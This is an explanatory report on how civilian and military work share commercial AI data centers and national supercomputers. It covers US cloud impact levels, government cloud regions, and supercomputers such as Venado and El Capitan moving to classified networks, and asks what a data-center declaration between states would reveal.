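# Mixed civilian and government use of commercial AI data centers

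## What a mixed-use AI data center is and why states might declare one

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. Many of the largest belong to commercial cloud companies, which rent computing to customers such as banks, hospitals, AI developers and, increasingly, armed forces and intelligence agencies. A mixed-use site is a computing site that serves both civilian users and a government's military, intelligence or weapons users. Some national supercomputers are also mixed-use, since scientists and weapons designers share them.

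States that worry about each other's military AI have an interest in mixed-use AI data centers. One modest step that might ease the worry is a declaration, in which one state gives others agreed facts about a site, such as its location, owner and capacity. The question here is what another government would learn about a state's military AI effort from such a declaration.

### Machines, tenants and regions

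The most important hardware in an AI data center is the accelerator, a chip built for the parallel arithmetic that AI requires. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Each server holds several accelerators, and a fast internal network connects thousands of them so that they can work on a single job. The site also has storage, batteries, backup generators, transformers and extensive cooling equipment.

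Electrical power is a rough measure of a data center's size. An Nvidia H100, an accelerator from 2022, draws up to about 700 watts, or roughly double that with its share of the server, network and cooling. A 100-megawatt site could therefore run around 70,000 of them. Newer chips do far more work per watt, so two sites with the same power supply can differ widely in computing capacity.

A tenant is a customer whose work runs in a cloud provider's data center. Tenants usually choose a cloud region, a group of data centers that the provider offers as one location, rather than a specific building. Amazon's Northern Virginia region, for example, includes many separate buildings. The provider's software then assigns the work to machines. So neither a contract that names a region nor a building's address shows which tenants use the building. An AI company may also rent the machines and sell the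 use of its model to a ministry, in which case the cloud provider may know only the AI company as its customer.

The computers in an AI data center do two broad kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces an AI model. The computers repeatedly predict parts of an enormous body of text, images or other data, measure the error, and adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce it. For a leading model, this occupies thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Anyone with access to the resulting numbers, called the model weights, can copy them to another site. Inference is running the finished model. A user sends a question or a picture, and the computers use the weights to compute an answer. A single request needs only a few chips for a short time, and a provider can spread millions of requests over many sites.

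The difference between training and inference matters to anyone trying to judge a site from outside. A big training run is one long, concentrated job, while inference is a stream of small ones. A request to summarize an intercepted message places much the same load on the hardware as a request to summarize a novel.

### Government use is not the same as military use

Much of what governments buy from cloud companies is for ordinary civilian administration. NASA, the US civilian space agency, keeps a large archive of satellite observations of the Earth in Amazon's cloud, where climate researchers and crop forecasters can access it. Storing tax records and managing hospital appointments are also civilian uses. A declaration that reported only "government tenants" would not distinguish these uses, which have no military content, from those described below.

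Intelligence work is harder to classify. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, is part of the US Defense Department and supports combat units. It has also mapped damage for relief agencies after hurricanes. The customer, the images and quite possibly the software are the same in both cases, and only the purpose differs.

Another use is military operations and logistics. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists what modern forces want from cloud computing: combining data from many sensors, surveillance and reconnaissance, decision support, autonomous systems, and targeting. Logistics includes more routine jobs, such as predicting which spare parts a fleet of trucks will need. A defense ministry's account can also include civilian work. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, operates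 flood-control dams, and a river forecast that it runs in a commercial cloud is army use only in the sense that it is recorded under the army's account.

In weapons design, by contrast, the label on an account can make military work look civilian. The American laboratories that design nuclear warheads answer to the Department of Energy, a civilian department, so a list of a site's Defense Department tenants would not include them.

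The quantity of interest is the military share, the fraction of a site's computing that goes to military work over a stated period. It depends heavily on which work counts as military. Suppose a site gives 10 percent of its computing to government tenants: 4 percent to tax and health services, 3 to intelligence, 2 to military operations and logistics, and 1 to weapons design. Its military share is 3 percent, or 6 if the two states have agreed to count intelligence. An official could honestly quote either figure or the 10 percent government share, and a foreign reader who did not know the counting rule could be wrong by a factor of three.

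A small share can still be important. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examined how states could check rules on computing that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. They note that much smaller systems may often be enough for narrow military applications.

### How civilian and military work share a site

UNIDIR states flatly that the same data centers support both military and civilian workloads. "The same data center" can mean several different physical arrangements, however:

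- Civilian and military tenants may use the same machines. Software and encryption keep their work apart, an arrangement called logical separation. A server can handle a retailer's orders and a defense agency's records on the same afternoon, or at the same moment.
- They may use separate machines in one building, perhaps in a locked room or cage with its own staff. This is physical separation, though the two sides still share the power supply, the cooling and the roof.
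- One operator may run separate buildings for them. The clearest case is the classified region, a cloud region that the provider reserves for secret government work and cuts off from the public internet. (The US Defense Department grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, on a scale of "impact levels" from 2 to 6.)
- They may take turns. One machine runs open science for some hours or months and weapons calculations for others, which is a common pattern at national supercomputers.
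- A commercial site may stand on military land. In 2025 the US Air Force invited companies to lease ground on several of its bases for AI data centers. The fence and the gate guards at such a site are military, while the computing inside could be wholly civilian.

A large provider can use several of these arrangements at once, even on one campus. They differ a good deal in how firmly they fix the military share of computing. Where tenants use the same machines, that share can change from hour to hour as the software assigns work. A separate building limits the military share to the number of chips the building can hold. Putting a data center on military land doesn't determine how much of its computing is military, although this arrangement looks the most military from the air.

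### What a declaration is for

Suppose one state's satellites show a gigawatt data center campus under construction in a rival state. The owner is a private company with hundreds of millions of consumer customers and a defense contract. Analysts can estimate how much computing the site will hold but cannot see what it will be used for. Cautious planners will tend to assume the worst and recommend building something to match it. The rival's planners see that response and reason the same way.

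States use confidence-building measures to counter this sort of spiral. These are steps meant to reduce mistrust, such as exchanging information, without necessarily limiting what states may do. For example, under an agreement India and Pakistan signed in 1988, each gives the other a list of its nuclear installations every January, with their latitude and longitude, and both promise not to attack the listed sites. The agreement does not restrict what either country does inside those installations, and the exchange has continued through several military crises.

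A declaration of AI data centers could work in a similar way. A state declaring a mixed-use site might hope to show that a frightening-looking campus is mostly commercial, while the receiving state would want to know about the rest. Both would also gain a baseline, so they could ask about specific changes from one year's declaration to the next.

A declaration reports facts, a limit restricts what is allowed, and verification checks whether the declared facts are true. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, contained all three. It capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 (a limit), required each side to hand over data about its forces twice a year (a declaration), and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year so that each side could check the other's data (verification). For a data center, "this site holds 50,000 accelerators and a tenth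 of their work is military" is a declaration, and "no more than a tenth of their work may be military" is a limit. Inspectors could verify the number of accelerators by counting them on site, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates as highly feasible within a year, but the count would not verify the military share of the work.

Proposals for AI agreements combine these elements in very different proportions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), one of the more demanding, sets out a draft treaty that would move nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. A declaration alone requires far less, because all chips and tenants stay where they are.

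It also proves far less. Baker and colleagues use "declared" to mean self-reported. In their scheme, verification then tests the declarations and can lead to enforcement. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, likewise says that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight, though it accepts that a gradual approach might have to begin with self-reporting. An unchecked declaration still has some value, because a defector, a leaked contract or a rival's intelligence service may later expose a lie. But that risk deters a state only from lies that somebody has a fair chance of catching.

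The facts about large AI sites that are easiest to declare are also the ones a rival is most likely to know already. UNIDIR describes the biggest data centers as often the size of small cities and hard to hide, and the draft superintelligence treaty assumes that intelligence agencies probably know where the large ones are. Confirming what rivals know and giving an official figure for capacity still have some value, but rivals most lack knowledge of how the sites are used. Baker and colleagues stress that locating a data center is far from determining what it does. In March 2026, for example, drones struck three Amazon data centers in the Gulf, whose locations were plainly no secret. UNIDIR, writing seven weeks later, found no public information to establish whether those sites had been contributing directly to military operations.

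States have reasons to withhold even basic facts about a data center. The Scientific Advisory Board warns of a trade-off between transparency and security, because disclosing a site's location or computing capacity could inadvertently reveal other strategic secrets. For example, a government that publishes the capacity of each site helps a rival estimate the largest model that government could train. An enemy may also treat a declaration of military tenants as a list of targets.

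### The diplomatic position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no state appears to be declaring its AI data centers to another. This is an inference from government announcements, which might not reveal a confidential exchange. But the United States and China, the most likely pair, publicly described their AI diplomacy during the autumn, and the published accounts include nothing about exchanging information on computing sites.

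China's commerce ministry said in September that those talks began with the two countries' first dialogue on AI, held during a round of economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that Washington wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). That transparency could in principle extend to data centers, but the talks produced something narrower.

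After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. On the Chinese side, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two items. An incident channel is not a substitute for a declaration, because it carries messages after something has gone wrong, whereas a declaration describes an ongoing state of affairs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what notifications each side would owe.

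In November Bessent added that the two sides would share methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This concerns the models, not the data centers where they run. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Of the autumn's developments, only this one deals directly with military AI. It is a promise about conduct, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither government had explained how it would work. It has a precedent in the two countries' November 2024 agreement on AI in nuclear command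 and control, which *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed as the foundation for an official dialogue on military AI.

Researchers have gone further than the diplomats. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published days after the Shenzhen meeting, is more guarded. It says that the methods vary in maturity, and that arrangements both governments could accept will need more research and testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The unfinished business AsiaOne lists for that meeting is about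 tariffs.

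## How commercial clouds keep defense work apart from civilian work

The United States publishes the rules a commercial cloud must follow before it may hold defense data, so the American case is the easiest to study. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs the Defense Department's networks and approves the cloud services the department's offices may use. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) contains the rules.

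The amount of separation DISA requires depends on the data's impact level. The Defense Department originally had six levels but later merged level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4, so the numbering has gaps.

| Level | Information | Who may share servers with a defense tenant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public, or unclassified and of low sensitivity | Anyone |
| 4 | Unclassified but legally protected | US public bodies and their suppliers; on some services, other companies too |
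| 5 | More sensitive unclassified data, including national security systems | Federal agencies and contractors working for them |
| 6 | Classified up to Secret | Federal agencies and contractors working for them, in an approved facility |

### One program at four levels

Suppose an Army office has a program that predicts which truck parts will fail. At first the program uses only a published parts catalog, which is level 2 data, so the office can run it in the ordinary public cloud, alongside online shops and student projects. Users reach it over the internet. Amazon publishes the internet addresses that each of its regions uses, so the address of a public website can show an outsider which region it runs in, but not which building or server.

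The office then adds repair records from real vehicles. These are "controlled unclassified information", which agencies must protect even though it is not classified, and they move the program to level 4. DISA still allows a public cloud at this level, so on some approved services the program could share a physical server with a company's payroll system. The provider must show that its logical separation between customers is strong. Typically, a program called a hypervisor divides each server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers and cannot read one another's memory, while encryption protects each customer's stored data. The provider must also watch for attempts to cross these boundaries and be able to give a court another customer's files without handing over the Army's.

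At level 4, Army staff usually connect through gateways on the department's unclassified network. An outsider cannot distinguish this from commercial use, because the building and its power draw are the same and a rival who tapped the cable would find encrypted traffic.

Next the office connects its program to a system that commanders use to direct troops. US law treats such a system as a national security system even if it holds nothing classified, so the program now needs level 5. At this level DISA requires physical separation from every tenant outside the federal government, including state and local governments. Logical separation is enough between federal tenants, so the Army's program can still share a server with the Forest Service, but no longer with the state of Virginia. An outsider who knew that a building held only level 5 servers could therefore infer that its users were federal,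 but not how many were military.

Finally, planners load an overseas deployment schedule that is classified Secret. That raises the program to level 6, where the provider must run it on dedicated infrastructure in a facility approved for classified work. The cloud's management systems must be inside the same closed environment, users connect over the department's Secret network, and staff with access must be US citizens. DISA expects the equipment to be an exact or close copy of what the provider sells commercially.

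Level 6 work has the most signs that an outsider can look for. The provider may announce a new classified region, and job advertisements for technicians with security clearances can suggest where it is. But the approved facility need not be a separate building, because DISA requires only a secure room for equipment on military premises.

Anything above Secret falls outside the guide. DISA refers those customers to cloud services that the intelligence agencies offer under their own rules.

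The truck program was military logistics from the start. As it moved from level 2 to level 6, its data became more sensitive but its purpose barely changed. Impact levels are therefore a poor proxy for military use. Level 4 includes data "used in direct support of military or contingency operations", which may be on shared commercial hardware, while some classified work is hardly military. Palmer's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* gives personnel records and translation for humanitarian efforts as examples of Secret and Top Secret data. A state that declared only its level 6 computing would leave out the military work at level 4 and count classified work with little military purpose.

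The approvals also do not identify sites. DISA authorizes a particular cloud service and expressly does not authorize the data centers that host it. The provider gives its government customer a list of the places where the data could be at any given time, and updates the list as it adds locations.

### What counts as physical separation

The level 5 rule applies to equipment, not buildings. DISA defines a cloud's infrastructure as its servers, storage and the network that connects them, and disregards the surrounding space except at level 6, so a level 5 server can stand in the same hall as a retailer's servers.

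Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* describes a "software-defined community cloud" that received level 5 authorization in 2022. A community cloud admits only one class of customer, in this case government users, and "software-defined" means that software separates them from other customers. Google states that the service does not rely on physical infrastructure separate from its public data centers. The software keeps the data in the United States, limits technical support to vetted staff there, enforces encryption, and blocks developers from using unapproved products.

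It isn't clear how Google's arrangement satisfies a rule that requires physical separation. Google lists "logical segmentation" among its controls and does not say whether federal customers get servers to themselves. Its software may assign whole servers to federal tenants for as long as they need them, then return them to the general pool. Google is able to do this, since it already sells whole-server reservations to ordinary customers. Alternatively, DISA may have accepted logical separation as sufficient. The guide could allow this, because one passage permits logical separation of unclassified defense work at levels 2, 4 and 5, though that is hard to reconcile with the stricter passage on level 5. DISA also considers providers' proposed equivalents case by case, and in January 2025 it was reviewing the level 5 passage.

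For a foreign government trying to judge military use, it matters less than it might seem whether Google separates tenants by server or only by software. Separation by server would let an inspector with the right records count the machines doing federal work at a given moment, while separation by software could put federal and other work on the same machine. But a large AI job usually takes every accelerator in a server, so a server running one would usually do only one kind of work at a time. With either method, the amount of federal work can change overnight.

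Google is unusually open about where its data centers are. It publishes a list of their towns and the cloud region each belongs to, and states that only US regions are suitable for defense work at levels 2 to 5. The us-central1 region, for example, has two sites in Council Bluffs, Iowa, and one in Papillion, Nebraska. A foreign reader can therefore use the list to find where military work might run, but can't tell from it which sites actually run that work.

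### Separate government regions

Amazon and Microsoft rely much more on separate regions for government customers. Amazon opened GovCloud, its region for sensitive unclassified work, in 2011. The heise online article *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies* describes Amazon's government regions as physically and logically separate from its commercial cloud, and Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025) also refers to dedicated facilities.

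Even a government region mixes defense and civilian work. GovCloud also admits state agencies and private companies in regulated industries. Amazon counts more than 11,000 government agencies among its cloud customers, most of which cannot be armed forces or intelligence services. Locating a GovCloud building would narrow down the possible tenants but would not show how much of the work there is military.

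Microsoft divides customers of its office software more finely. Its *DoD IL5 overview* lists one environment for federal, state, local and tribal governments, another with level 4 controls for federal agencies and defense contractors, and a third exclusively for the Defense Department. The tenant list for the third environment identifies the military user, but that environment handles email, documents and video calls, and reveals little about where the department trains or runs AI models. Those jobs belong on Azure, Microsoft's general cloud. Azure's government regions are separate from its commercial ones, but they also admit state and local agencies, which the level 5 rule treats as outsiders. Microsoft has therefore advised level 5 customers there to separate their work physically by renting virtual machines that each fill a whole server.

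Classified regions are separated more strictly from civilian work. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, opened its first Top Secret region in 2014 and its first Secret region in 2017. It describes the Secret region as air-gapped, meaning cut off from outside networks. In October 2025, AWS announced a second Secret region and gave its location only as the western United States (AWS, 2025).

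For classified work, unlike level 5 work, Google offers a separate air-gapped product, which Palmer says agencies can host, control and manage themselves. Some classified computing on Google's technology may therefore be in government buildings that don't appear on any list of Google's data centers. A declaration organized by provider would need to specify which of these sites it covered.

The tenants of classified regions are also changing. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that builds and maintains American nuclear warheads, announced a cloud environment, set up with Amazon, for data classified as Secret/Restricted Data (NNSA 2026). Restricted Data is the legal category that covers nuclear warhead design. The environment supports simulation and digital engineering, and links the laboratories that design warheads with the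 plants that make them. The announcement did not give the environment's location.

On the same day, Amazon opened its Secret cloud to private defense companies. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that this followed several years of work with DISA and the agency that oversees contractors' security. Contractors had generally run classified projects on their own premises. Amazon says the new service lets them set up a classified environment in days instead of the months it usually takes to buy and install hardware. The aerospace company Northrop Grumman was the first to use it, in the older of the two Secret regions. Because the account holder is a company, a declaration that listed a site's government tenants could omit a weapons manufacturer.

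### Who knows how much computing the military uses

The Defense Department can prevent cloud providers from reading the data it stores with them. The Defense Information Systems Agency requires that defense systems at every level be able to encrypt stored data with keys that the department alone controls. The department can keep the keys on its own network, rent a tamper-resistant device that only it manages, or use a provider's key service that the National Security Agency has evaluated and approved. If someone puts a secret file in an unclassified cloud by mistake, the department can destroy the key and make the file unreadable, without alerting the provider that the file was there.

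Encrypting stored data protects them less while they are in use, because a processor normally has to decrypt them first. DISA acknowledges that a provider's employees could gain access to customers' information through their duties, which is one reason it requires background checks.

The provider knows a good deal about how much computing a defense customer uses. Unless the contract says otherwise, it owns the logs of customer access and usage that it needs for billing, as well as its data for capacity planning. Suppose a defense account rents 512 accelerators for 30 days. The provider can bill for 368,640 accelerator-hours, and it knows the dates and the region. It may also be able to tell from the internal network traffic whether the chips worked as one tightly connected group, as they do in training, or mostly on their own, as in much inference. But it can't tell from any of this whether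 the customer was training a model to read X-rays in Army hospitals or to find missile launchers in satellite images.

How much more the provider knows about a customer's work depends on the service it sells. A customer who rents bare machines installs its own software, and the provider sees little beyond the machines' load. If the customer instead uses the provider's AI service, its requests go to software the provider runs, so the provider can at least count them and record which model answered. DISA notes that with some services a provider might have intentional access to a customer's content.

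Information about government use may be split among several companies. DISA gives the example of one company whose software runs on a second company's cloud in a third company's data center, and applies its requirements to all three. The data center owner knows how much power the cloud company draws, but only the software company may know how much of the use comes from the Army. If a government compiled its declaration from the data center owner's records, the whole arrangement would appear as one commercial tenant.

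Even with full access to its own records, a provider can have trouble tying a particular file to a particular machine. Cloud storage software makes many copies of files and moves them around, and DISA warns that this makes physical locations "difficult or impossible to ascertain". Machine-hours are easier to trace because customers are billed for them. A provider could in principle add up the hours on all its defense accounts at a site as a sensible starting point for estimating the military share.

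That total would have gaps, partly because a defense contractor may use one commercial account for both missile parts and airliner parts. In classified regions, the detailed usage records are probably kept where only cleared staff can see them, because DISA puts a level 6 cloud's management systems inside the closed environment. The provider would then have the number a foreign government wanted but no authority to release it.

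### Amazon's new government capacity

In the largest announced expansion, Amazon said in November 2025 that it would invest up to $50 billion in computing for the US government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts across GovCloud and its Secret and Top Secret regions. If that figure includes cooling, it is enough power for roughly 900,000 H100 accelerators, though Amazon will install newer chips that each draw more power. The company did not say how it would divide the capacity among the three kinds of region, so the classified portion could be anything from a small fraction to most of it.

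Amazon planned to break ground in 2026. MeriTalk noted at the time that Amazon had given neither locations nor a detailed construction schedule. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that construction has begun, and Amazon's June summary of its government business mentioned the investment but gave no news of construction. This is weak evidence of delay, since a company has good reasons not to publicize the site of a Top Secret data center.

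A more specific plan followed in August 2026. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia would provide 100,000 GPUs for federal and national security work at level 6 and above. The companies described this as part of an expansion that would add 2 million GPUs to Amazon's cloud worldwide in 2027 and 2028. If that total includes the government's GPUs, they make up 5 percent of it.

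If each GPU needs roughly 2 to 4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, 100,000 GPUs would need 200 to 400 megawatts. That would be between a sixth and a third of the 1.3 gigawatts, if both announcements concern the same buildings. Amazon, too, says the companies plan to build the 100,000 GPUs, so the number doesn't show what the government can use today.

A rival could assess hardware on this scale, set aside for classified work, more easily than federal jobs scattered through Google's public data centers. If it found the buildings, it could work out from their power supply the most classified government work that could be done there. That figure would combine intelligence, weapons design and civilian agencies' classified work, but exclude military work at levels 2 to 5, which would run elsewhere.

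Amazon is also offering customers credits to move into its classified regions. It has set aside up to $20 million for defense companies and up to $1 billion, available until October 2030, for intelligence agencies that transfer work from their own computers. Amazon says many of the agencies' workloads have yet to move, and that the CIA's director has confirmed the agency will use the credits.

These transfers would make it harder to compare declarations from one year to the next. Suppose an intelligence agency closes a computer room in its headquarters and moves the work to Amazon. Declared government use of Amazon's sites goes up, but the country's total intelligence computing stays the same. A foreign analyst who saw only the declared sites could mistake the move for a buildup. The government could also pass off a real buildup as a transfer of existing work.

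### Commercial data centers on military land

Some commercial data centers may soon be built on military bases. In 2025 the Air Force offered developers land on five bases, and the Army has sought developers for sites on its own posts. US law lets the armed services lease out land they do not currently need for payment in cash or in kind. Usually the developer pays for the building, owns it and finds the customers, while the armed forces get rent and may or may not become a customer. Even after signing a lease, the developer still needs environmental approval, a power supply and tenants before any accelerator runs.

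If the service took part of its rent as computing time, the site would be mixed-use from the day it opened, but with a cash-only rent it might have no military work.

Under DISA's definitions, equipment counts as on the Defense Department's premises only if it is inside a protected perimeter under the direct control of defense personnel and subject to the department's security policies. A private data center that its owner runs under its own rules would not obviously qualify, even on leased base land.

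Equipment in a wholly commercial building can count as "virtually on-premises" if the department's network extends to it and it serves only the department's own private cloud. The equipment must also be in a physically separate space, with cameras outside and controlled entry that logs everyone who comes and goes. The space can be a room, a caged area or a single locked cabinet with sides that cannot be removed. One rack of Nvidia's recent systems holds 72 accelerators, and a cabinet of that size could run a capable language model for a military headquarters in a building otherwise used by banks and retailers, with no sign of it from the street.

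## National supercomputers shared by scientists and weapons designers

A government usually owns a national supercomputer, and officials decide who may use it and for what, whereas commercial clouds rent computing to the armed forces as they do to other customers. Nuclear weapons designers have long been among the heaviest users of national supercomputers. The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992, so its weapons laboratories rely on simulation to judge whether aging warheads would still work. Their programs calculate how metals, gases and radiation behave at extreme temperatures and pressures. Astronomers who simulate exploding stars need similar calculations, so the same machines tend to suit both groups.

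### How a center divides a machine

A supercomputer consists of hundreds or thousands of servers, called nodes, on a fast internal network. Supercomputing centers measure its use in node hours, each equal to one node working for one hour. A research team applies for time, and if reviewers approve the proposal, the team receives a budget of node hours, called an allocation.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, awards computing time for open research through a yearly competition. Hill, Pankajakshan and colleagues report in *Computing Grand Challenge Program for Open Science* that the lab awarded more than 5 million node hours in 2025, with 100,000 to 200,000 for each of the top projects. Tuolumne, the fastest machine in the program, has 1,152 nodes (Draeger, 2025), so a team with 200,000 node hours could use the whole machine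 for about a week.

Teams normally use their hours in smaller pieces. A user submits a job to a queue, stating how many nodes it needs and for how long, and a scheduling program starts the job when enough nodes are free. The machine may be running dozens of unrelated jobs at once, and the mix may change within an hour.

Some users pay for computing time instead of competing for it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory sells blocks of time on its shared unclassified machines, including to projects it carries out for outside sponsors. A project can also help pay for a machine in return for a portion of it for the machine's lifetime.

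Allocations also change during the year. The Energy Department, which owns the national laboratories, runs a separate competition for time on its open-science machines. According to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025), the department will take back a percentage of projects' unused hours in November 2026 and March 2027 and give them to other projects. Even if no one misreported anything, a declaration based on January's allocations could be wrong by spring.

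Queues and allocations divide a machine among people who may use the same network, but secret work needs a separate network. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has an open computing facility and a physically isolated secure one, which may hold warhead design data classified up to Secret. The open facility has two main zones for users. The collaboration zone holds most of the facility's machines, while the restricted zone may also hold sensitive but unclassified information about nuclear facilities and naval reactors, so data on the open side can include military technology.

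Because the secure facility is isolated, a machine can do open science and classified work only at different times. For years, the American laboratories have used new machines for open science first and then moved them to classified work. Roadrunner, installed at Los Alamos in 2008, did unclassified science before it moved, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *100 Supercomputers Later, Los Alamos High-Performance Computing Still Supports National Security Mission*. Livermore's Sequoia did the same. Johnston (2013) reported that after the move, Sequoia worked exclusively for the nuclear weapons simulation program.

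The open period helps the weapons program as well as the scientists. Johnston quotes an official who credited Sequoia's early science runs with preparing the machine for its later work. New supercomputers have many faults, which are probably easier to find while the manufacturer's engineers can work on the machine without security clearances.

### Venado's move to a classified network

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico opened a supercomputer called Venado in April 2024. Its 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper "superchips" each combine an ordinary processor with an accelerator, and another 920 superchips contain only ordinary processors. In its first year, researchers used it to study materials, DNA and disease treatment, and the resilience of power grids.

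In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI models on its Venado supercomputer. The laboratory also said that Venado would move to a classified network, where researchers from the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, would share it. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that Microsoft would help with the installation, and still described Venado as a machine for materials science, astrophysics and renewable energy.

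Los Alamos National Laboratory moved its Venado supercomputer to a secure network in spring 2025. In the laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), published on May 1, Mark Chadwick, who oversees simulation and computing there, said that this had always been the plan and that it had happened quickly because AI was advancing so fast. By late August, Venado was running an OpenAI reasoning model, which Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified as o3.

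Officials described Venado's new work only in general terms. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) mentions studies of how plutonium ages and of safeguards against biological threats. The plutonium studies bear directly on warheads, which have plutonium cores, but the biological work might have nothing to do with weapons design. The agency's acting head spoke of using AI to analyze diagnostic data, improve the design of experiments and run facilities better. Venado's place on a classified network therefore doesn't by itself show that all of its work is military, and no published figure separates the military work from the rest.

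Suppose the United States had declared Venado to another government in 2024 and again in August 2025. These are the entries that would have changed:

| Fact | 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Los Alamos, New Mexico | Same |
| Owner | US Energy Department | Same |
| Accelerators | 2,560 | Same |
| Network | Unclassified | Classified |
| Main users | Researchers in open science | The three weapons laboratories |
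| Main work | Materials, disease, power grids | Plutonium aging, biological threats, other national security research |
| OpenAI model installed | None announced | o3 |

A declaration that listed only location, owner and capacity would have been identical and accurate in both years, because no chips had moved. Technicians change a machine's network from inside the building, so satellite images would be unlikely to show the change.

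Annual declarations could also have hidden the change for months. If the two governments had exchanged them each January, as India and Pakistan do for their nuclear installations, the January 2025 declaration could truthfully have described Venado as an open-science machine, and the next would not have been due until at least eight months after the move. Foreign governments learned of the move sooner only because Los Alamos wanted to publicize its partnership with OpenAI.

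They might have guessed that Venado would be moved to secret work, because Roadrunner and Sequoia had set a clear precedent and a new machine at a weapons laboratory is an obvious candidate. But they couldn't have known from the precedent when the move would happen, and Chadwick's remark about speed suggests that even the laboratory had expected it to happen later.

Venado is also small by the standards of commercial AI. Amazon and Nvidia's plan for classified federal work involves 100,000 GPUs, about 40 times as many as Venado has. Venado would rank far down a list of American sites by size, although its users include the people responsible for the country's nuclear warheads.

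Civilian researchers may eventually regain some of the open computing they lost on Venado. When Los Alamos announced that o3 was running, it also said it planned another AI machine for basic science in 2026. A foreign government would need to track the whole laboratory, not just Venado, to see whether open computing had ended or moved to another machine.

### El Capitan and its unclassified companion

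Livermore's more durable way of serving both kinds of user is to buy two machines of the same design. El Capitan, which Science & Technology Review's *Introducing El Capitan* describes as the fastest supercomputer in the world in benchmark tests, does classified work. Tuolumne uses the same AMD chips and does unclassified work. El Capitan's predecessor, Sierra, had a similar companion called Lassen, a Livermore official said in an interview for the Exascale Computing Project's *Siting the El Capitan Exascale Supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*.

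El Capitan's first nodes arrived in March 2024, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory formally accepted the machine that October, according to *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025). It ran unclassified jobs until mid-March 2025, then moved to the classified environment, where weapons researchers began using it. The laboratory (2026) says El Capitan now allows detailed modeling of weapons and estimates of the uncertainty in their performance.

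Staff used El Capitan's unclassified months largely to prepare it for classified work. To certify that it was ready, they had to run at least three unclassified programs belonging to Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC), the federal program that pays for nuclear weapons simulation. One of them, Ares, calculated how fluids mix under pressure, dividing the problem into 97.5 billion cells. It had four times the throughput it had achieved on Sierra while using half as many nodes. The acceptance tests also included cosmology and climate programs, which helped show that the weapons computer worked, though someone looking only at job names might take them for civilian research.

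The move greatly changed Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's totals. The laboratory's *Livermore Computing Systems Summary* lists 23 machines with their networks, sponsors and peak speeds in petaflops, or quadrillions of calculations per second.

| | Peak speed (petaflops) | Share of Livermore's total |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 2,746 | 83.6% |
| Other classified machines | 148 | 4.5% |
| Tuolumne | 289 | 8.8% |
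| Other unclassified machines | 101 | 3.1% |

Classified machines account for 88.1 percent of the laboratory's total computing power. If El Capitan were still on the open network, they would account for 4.5 percent. Moving El Capitan to the classified network therefore shifted more than four-fifths of the laboratory's computing power without changing its location or total speed.

The line between classified and unclassified machines also does not separate weapons work from science. The systems summary lists ASC as a sponsor of all 13 unclassified machines, including Tuolumne. Draeger's slides list Tuolumne among the systems that programmers used to prepare their codes for El Capitan, and describe early access to such hardware as critical. Conversely, a general laboratory program, not ASC, sponsors Pinot, a small classified machine. If two governments agreed to count only classified machines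 as military, 88 percent of Livermore's capacity would count. If they counted every machine that ASC sponsors, almost 100 percent would. Neither rule would measure actual use, because both treat a shared machine as entirely military or entirely civilian.

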